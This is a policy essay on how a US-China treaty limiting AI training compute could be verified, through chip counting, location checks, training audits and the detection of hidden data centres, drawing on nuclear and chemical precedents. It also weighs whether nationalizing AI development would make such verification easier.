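Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and a treaty requires companies to declare any training run of at least that size. After two years the same capability would need 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could reach it without having to declare the run. The table assumes a run of 100 days on H100s working at the speed given above.

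| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 28,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but treaties change slowly. The compute needed would fall by a factor of six in the 20 months that the Novichok additions took, and by about 30 per cent even in the four months before a change to the Additional Protocol's list takes effect. An AI treaty would need a way to change its threshold within four months, or a threshold that fell automatically each year.

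An automatic schedule could still fail, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress at once. A lower threshold would also cover more companies, universities and hospitals, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

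Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research that makes training more efficient. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and rely partly on whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking training on monitored chips for forbidden methods. This would stop companies from using a banned discovery in their largest data centres, but not in secret ones.

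Research controls would be much more intrusive than anything in the chemical system, because the research itself would be what inspectors came to see.

### Choosing sites and counting chips

There are few enough large data centres to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need. An inspectorate that made 3,000 visits a year, as the IAEA does, could go to each at least twice a year. The estimate probably missed some Chinese sites, and companies have built many more data centres since then, but it also includes data centres that do no AI work.

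Inspectors could not visit every smaller site each year. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. At 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would need three to ten years to visit each one once, so they would have to choose sites by risk or at random, as the OPCW does.

Visiting a data centre and counting its chips requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of a company's 10,000 H100s were missing and inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

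The calculation works only if each serial number belongs to a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs, citing an American case in which smugglers allegedly filled a site with non-working copies of servers and put genuine-looking stickers on them. Inspectors can also switch on an advanced chip and verify its identity using its unique cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

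The same key can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because the owner could have delayed it or sent it by a long route. And if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

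Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This need not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. For a treaty, an international office would presumably have to replace the embassy, since China would be unlikely to send its chips to American diplomats.

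Inspectors could combine these methods, as nuclear inspectors combine seals, cameras and visits. They could time the replies from every declared chip, ask for a live video tour if something looked wrong, and travel to the site if the tour did not explain it.

Chip accounting has gaps, like the "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Even a register that covered 99 per cent of the chips would leave out 202,000. If those were H100s, they could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

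### Checking what the chips have done

A chip count shows only what a company could have trained, so inspectors trying to learn what it did train could start with its electricity use. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an estimate of the computing operations (FLOP) it performed, but warn that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

The company's 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the company said it had used all of this to answer customers' questions, and the inspectors' estimate was off by 3 per cent, the error would be about as large as a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could also learn little from a power meter about what the chips are calculating. Scher and Thiergart expect training to be hard to identify from power use when a state is trying to disguise it.

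A more promising method limits the connections between chips. During training, large numbers of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas inference, such as answering a question in text, requires much less communication between groups of chips. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but allow each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of the building. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. The method would suit a site declared for inference, but not one where the company was allowed to train models.

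Inspectors could check permitted training by repeating part of it. Baker draws on a 2023 design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model as it learns and the company keeps a record of its data and settings. Inspectors choose two snapshots, rerun the training between them and see whether they get the same result. To hide a forbidden run, the company would have to invent a training history that reproduced its snapshots, or keep the run out of the records altogether.

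*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world. Inspectors could then use the record to check the company's account of what it ran. The method resembles the monitoring at Georges Besse II. But uranium has to enter an enrichment plant by the tonne, while a company could load its training data once and then need very little outside traffic for months.

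| Tool | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| On-site chip count | How many chips are at a site | In use for export checks |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Timed replies from chips | That a chip is near a certain place | Prototype, and Nvidia is developing a product |
| Energy measurement | Roughly how much computing a site has done | Meters exist, but the conversion to FLOP is rough |
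| Random return of chips | That an owner still has its chips | Proposal |
| Limited connections between chips | That a site cannot easily take part in large-scale training | Proposal using mostly existing technology |
| Repeating part of a training run | That the company's training records are true | Proposal |
| Tamper-proof processor beside each chip | What the chip has been doing | Proposal that might take up to two years to design and test |

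Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most verification tools still needed years of research. They thought inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology if governments gave them more physical access. Verification would then depend less on new technology and more on governments' consent, which they can withdraw at any time, as Iran did.

### Protecting model weights and code

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive, ready to use. A rival who obtained an inspector's photograph of a centrifuge would still need years of engineering work to build one. An AI company therefore has more to lose from one bad inspector than Urenco does.

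Counting chips, timing their replies and limiting their connections does not require access to a model's weights. Under managed access, the company could also cover screens and keep inspectors away from its programmers. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Governments that accepted this might well agree to declare data centres.

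Repeating a training run is far more sensitive, because inspectors would need the company's code, data and snapshots. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they call "a tall order". American and Chinese officials would each have to believe the other side had not tampered with the building or its chips.

Nvidia's newer chips can run a program in a protected area meant to hide data from the chip's operator. Inspectors could use this to test a model without copying it. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can withstand an attack by a determined state. Until chips can, the inspection methods that reveal the most about a training run will also put the most valuable secrets at risk.

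### Looking for undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of heat. One with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program trained to recognize data centres in satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

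The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In the worked example, the dangerous capability needs 28,900 chips today but only 9,600 a year from now, which is too few for satellites to detect reliably.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues mention several ways to hide one, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or placing the chips inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

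A cheat might also avoid building a large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one training run over long-distance connections. Each might look like an ordinary commercial site. Chemical companies could also split production between sites, but data is much easier to move than a partly made nerve agent.

People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. They also suggest interviewing staff regularly, because a cheating government could stop its employees from contacting anyone.

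Inspectors would then need a right to enter the suspected site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. No government has requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a right that inspectors can use on their own initiative, like complementary access, would probably be used more.

AI inspectors would have no lasting trace to find, like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors look for, because a company can erase its drives and switch the same chips to legal work within hours.

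There may be one exception. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that a model's weights keep a trace of the type of chip that trained it. He says this shows that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Nobody seems to have confirmed the claim independently. Even if it is right, inspectors could use the method only on weights they can obtain, and it would identify the type of chip but not the size of the training run.

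Model weights can also be copied, so closing a company's data centre does not undo the breach if the company has already finished a forbidden run and sent the weights abroad. Running the copy takes only chips, whereas a state that diverts plutonium still has to build each bomb. Under a treaty that limited AI training, inspectors would therefore have to detect a violation before the run ended, which in the example means within about 100 days.

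### What chip smuggling reveals about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides four years of evidence on how well a government can track them. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, possibly a third of the country's computing capacity. The upper figure is more than five times the lower, so the scale of smuggling is highly uncertain. Even 290,000 H100s could complete ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days.

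The best-documented case, the one with the dummy servers, involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors say that three men sent servers with banned Nvidia chips to China through a front company in South-East Asia. Surveillance footage allegedly shows two people using a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers. One of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four crimes, including obstruction of justice (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty and should go on trial in March 2027.

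*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes similar methods in five American prosecutions. The accused allegedly used companies that looked legitimate, sent the equipment through South-East Asia and changed its labels. The mustard gas ingredient that Van Anraat supplied reached Iraq in much the same way.

Governments already inspect some private data centre companies. In June 2025, American export officials and Singapore police checked Megaspeed, a private firm in Singapore that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and interviewed its chief executive. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the American authorities have since opened a criminal investigation but have not announced charges against the company or its head. Under the current administration,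 the American authorities have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

This record is good evidence that export checks alone cannot account for the world's chips. It is weaker evidence about whether a treaty could, because the United States is trying to keep chips out of China, which wants them, and has no right to inspect there. If China joined an agreement, its government would have to declare its chips and let inspectors in. The declaration would have to include chips that China was never supposed to have, so negotiators might need to promise that nobody would be punished for declaring them.

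### Outside access to developers in December 2026

Some governments can already examine private AI developers, though none of the existing arrangements verifies a treaty.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed enforcement from 2 August 2026.

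These powers apply to any private company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. They do not cover a model that a company or government trains elsewhere and keeps for itself. The Commission checks compliance with EU law on behalf of the EU and has no duty to report to the US or Chinese government. The threshold will also become outdated. In the worked example, the compute needed to reach the dangerous capability falls below 10^25 FLOP after about two years and one month.

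No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Since January 2026, however, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on audits.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for each company to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. President Trump called it morally binding, but the government cannot enforce it. According to Delo, the accord does not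 require companies to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines.

Some developers have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. These evaluators could learn much more than an inspector on a one-day visit. But a company can withdraw its pledge, so they are in a weaker position than IAEA inspectors, whose access is based on an agreement between a state and the agency.

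| Arrangement | Does it bind developers? | How far has it got? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models they offer in the EU | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's incident reports | Yes, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Companies have made pledges |
| American checks on exported chips | They bind exporters and buyers of the chips | Officials already visit sites abroad |

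Governments also need staff who can understand what they are shown. Delo reports that the American government's main centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad powers over its technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share those powers, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot make a company open its models to inspection. Officials from two Chinese agencies have visited developers to discuss limiting the release of their most advanced models.

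The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. The US Treasury Secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

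## Whether AI must be nationalized before it can be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each government would have to answer to the other for every data centre on its territory. Supporters of a single national project think a government could meet that obligation more reliably if it ran the country's frontier AI development itself.

Centralizing AI development means having one project instead of several, which is different from nationalizing it. A government could centralize development without nationalizing it by licensing one private company and closing down its rivals. China's nuclear power industry is nationalized but not centralized, because several state companies run its reactors.

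### The case for a single project

Most people who propose a single project are thinking about safety, security or national power, but several of their arguments also apply to a treaty.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers how competition could affect a developer close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The developer might need to pause while its staff worked on safeguards, but it could then lose the race if a rival was close behind. Bostrom does not say whether one developer would be better than many.

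*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, goes further. It argues for at least a short monopoly on AGI development, partly because even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. Forethought would rather have several democracies run the project than the United States alone, but the argument for a monopoly also applies to a national project. Under a treaty, a private company that kept to a training limit would worry that a competitor in the same country was cheating, while those running a single project would only have to worry about foreign competitors.

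A single project could also have a clear chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designs such a project for the US government without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Either the technical staff or the leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

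Warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A foreign government that suspected a breach could take its concern to one board instead of several companies, and the board could stop the work the same day.

Security is probably the best-supported argument for nationalization. A limit on training would be much less useful if someone could steal the weights of a finished model. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties and puts a national project first for security because a state can impose stricter rules on staff, buildings and computers.

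| Kind of project | Ranked first for | Ranked second for | Ranked last for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding races, peacefulness, resistance to misuse | Security against theft, safety, legitimacy |
| National project | Security against theft | Safety, legitimacy, feasibility | Avoiding races, peacefulness, resistance to misuse |
| US-led project with allies | Safety, legitimacy, avoiding races, peacefulness, resistance to misuse | Security against theft | Feasibility |

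The rankings are Belfield's own judgments and do not include ease of inspection. But Belfield ranks a national project last for peacefulness, which matters for a treaty. Belfield expects other states to fear that the project's owner will use advanced AI against them, and to respond by racing or threatening conflict. Nationalization could therefore make other governments less willing to sign an agreement, even if it gave inspectors a better-organized counterpart.

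### Private data centres would still need inspections

For a national project to be the only one in its country, nobody else there can train a frontier model. Forethought accepts this and would have member countries ban frontier training outside the project. Someone would then have to verify the ban at private data centres, with much the same inspections that a treaty with private developers would need.

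Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the United States and China each put 2 million of them into a national project, 16.2 million would remain outside. If those were all H100s, they could complete about 560 training runs of 10^26 FLOP every 100 days. Governments could take over these chips too, but they would then be nationalizing much of the cloud computing industry.

A single project would make it easier to monitor the training that a treaty still allowed. Belfield suggests doing all frontier training at one heavily protected cluster of chips, which would give inspectors fewer buildings to watch closely. But a government could get the same benefit by licensing private companies to do large training runs only at a few approved sites.

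### Government control without ownership

The American government already has a great deal of control over companies it does not own. Bostrom's example is defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The government is their main customer, decides which employees can see secrets, restricts what they tell foreigners and places its own staff in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make them put its orders first.

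Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the same act might let the President direct so much computing hardware to a government project that no company could train a frontier model outside it. That could have much the same effect as nationalization. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A regulator can also stop dangerous work quickly. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the privately owned Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed closed for about two years. An AI regulator with similar powers could halt a training run without owning the developer, as long as it knew about the run.

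Belfield's version of private regulation would add requirements in steps, first notification of each frontier training run, then a risk assessment, and eventually government approval. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to build up a large stock of chips. This is close to how the chemical and nuclear systems treat companies, but it would still leave several developers competing to train the best model the rules allow.

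Regulators may also be too slow. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations. He thinks close oversight could require government representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. This is a good argument for giving officials broad powers and good information, but the state could do that without owning any shares.

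Even Forethought's project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The governments would pay for the training runs and control the resulting AI. Whether that counts as nationalization depends on how much of the work the governments direct, but the companies could stay privately owned.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. In his main example, the company is American and each foreign government can own a large stake, up to perhaps 20 per cent. Some shares carry more votes than others, and citizens can buy certain classes of shares only if their country has agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

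The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from training more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalize it. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad to make seizing it harder. Bostrom hopes that rivals such as China would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it if they owned part of it.

Bostrom's model would not by itself let countries verify what AI companies do. A Chinese state fund with shares in an American developer would get dividends and votes, but no right to count chips or read training records. Bostrom says countries could combine his model with international monitoring. He also suggests that data centres could be made to run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages, so that several countries together could shut them down. He proposes this to protect investors from expropriation,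 but a similar system might help to enforce a treaty.

Wide ownership could also make a treaty harder to pass. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they would resist any government that threatened the company's profits. A treaty that limited the company's training runs would also threaten those profits, so the same leaders would have reason to oppose it.

### Why a state project could be harder to inspect

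A national project would probably do military work, and governments keep military work secret. Bostrom points out that only a few members of Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed during the Second World War. Harry Truman, President Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Bostrom expects a company that remains part of civilian society to be more open than a project run by security agencies.

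Existing inspection agreements also protect military secrets. The American voluntary offer to the IAEA excludes sites with direct national security significance, and Euratom's safeguards exclude material intended for defence. If an AI treaty contained a similar exception, moving a private developer into the defence department could exempt its data centres from inspection.

Military sites can be inspected, however. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemical weapons that governments had declared. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a state-owned missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules.

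The same treaty therefore covered a private American plant and a Soviet state plant. It could cover both because the two governments had agreed to let inspectors check vehicles leaving the sites. Secrecy makes consent harder to get, and a state project would usually be more secret than a private one, but these governments wanted the agreement enough to consent anyway.

### What the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed

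The best historical support for public ownership comes from the start of the nuclear age. In early 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led an American committee on how to control atomic energy. The committee relied on a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the group's most influential technical member.

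The consultants concluded that inspection would fail if each country kept its own uranium mines and plants for making bomb material, because rival governments would always be tempted to divert some of the material. They also expected that inspectors who only policed other people's work would fall behind the engineers they checked, and that the job would not attract the best scientists.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Countries and companies could carry out safer work under licence. Any uranium enrichment by anyone other than the authority would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what the uranium was for.

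The United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments later agreed on safeguards that left the plants with states and companies and relied on inspection, the approach the consultants had warned against.

The consultants were right about some difficulties. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, and a large reprocessing plant could lose enough plutonium for many bombs without the loss exceeding its normal measurement error. But they were too pessimistic about ordinary reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel no matter who owns it.

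Their report gives little support to nationalization, because they worried most about plants that national governments would own. An American state AI project and a Chinese one would create the kind of rivalry they wanted to avoid. The closest modern equivalent of their plan would be a project that both countries owned jointly, which Belfield considers neither feasible nor desirable.

Their simple rule could still be useful for AI. If only a few licensed large runs were legal, inspectors who found any other large run would know it was a violation without having to work out its purpose. A treaty could apply this rule to private developers by requiring licences, so governments would not need to own the companies.

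### From an American nuclear monopoly to private reactors

The US nuclear industry began under state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of nearly all the country's bomb-making material and the plants that produced it. Companies worked as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the enriched uranium inside them. A 1964 law let companies own the fuel too. That same year, the United States agreed to let the IAEA inspect a commercial reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, owned by a group of New England utilities.

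Supporters of nationalization can point out that the state controlled nuclear technology first and let companies in later. By 1964 the government had spent 18 years developing rules on licensing, secrecy and accounting. It also knew roughly how much enriched uranium the country had, because its own plants had made it. With AI, private companies came first, and governments would now have to track down millions of chips that those companies have already bought.

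But the government monopoly did not open American plants to international inspection. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, and the United States first accepted its inspections after it had begun to let private companies into the industry. The history therefore supports strong national rules and good records, which a government can create without taking over its AI developers.

Chemicals are a clearer precedent because the industry was already private when the Convention took effect in 1997. BASF, for example, had been making chemicals for more than 130 years. No country had to nationalize its chemical industry to join.

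### Objections to using these precedents for AI

The chemical industry may be an easier case than AI, because the Chemical Weapons Convention let companies keep making their main products. A limit on training would stop AI developers from making the better models their investors are paying for.

A treaty could soften the loss by letting companies keep selling their existing models and holding all their competitors to the same limit. Private companies have sometimes agreed to stop making a product on these terms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the following year DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making the main ones. But those gases were a small part of DuPont's business and it expected to sell substitutes, so the case is only modestly encouraging.

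Nationalization would not remove this cost. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars buying its AI developers would also lose money if it stopped them, and it might care even more about the military advantages of a better model. Shareholders would no longer lobby for the companies, but the officials who ran the project could become a new lobby.

The nuclear precedent has a different weakness. The United States and China, which lead in AI, accept IAEA inspections only by voluntary offer. If they will not give inspectors full access to civilian reactors, they may also refuse access to data centres they consider vital to national security.

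The best reply is that both countries accept routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member. An AI treaty could follow that model, but only if both governments agreed to limits on a technology in which they are still competing, and buying out the companies would not secure that agreement.

The hardest objection to answer is that treaties change too slowly. Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons treaty's lists took 20 months, and researchers can make an AI training threshold badly out of date in that time. A treaty could lower the threshold automatically and let a small technical board make urgent changes. National regulators could also add conditions to a licence much faster than governments can amend a treaty.

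An AI treaty could also ban models with certain dangerous abilities, whatever their size, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons it doesn't list. But as Belfield notes, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so to act before then, inspectors would still need a rule based on computing power.

The same outdated threshold would apply to a state project. The project's one advantage is that a government in charge of all its country's frontier research could slow that research while diplomats revised the rules. A licensing authority could do this too if the law let it suspend every large training run at once. Neither could slow research in a country outside the treaty.

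### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have not yet agreed on anything that inspectors could check. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the September dialogue and incident channel. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing American goals on 10 November, said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

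The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly. The accord commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

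Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their reported understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how commanders reached each decision. VOA reports that at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Verification does not seem to be on the agenda. Public accounts of the talks mention testing methods and warnings about incidents, but not limits on training, declarations of chips, visits to data centres or private ownership as an obstacle. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
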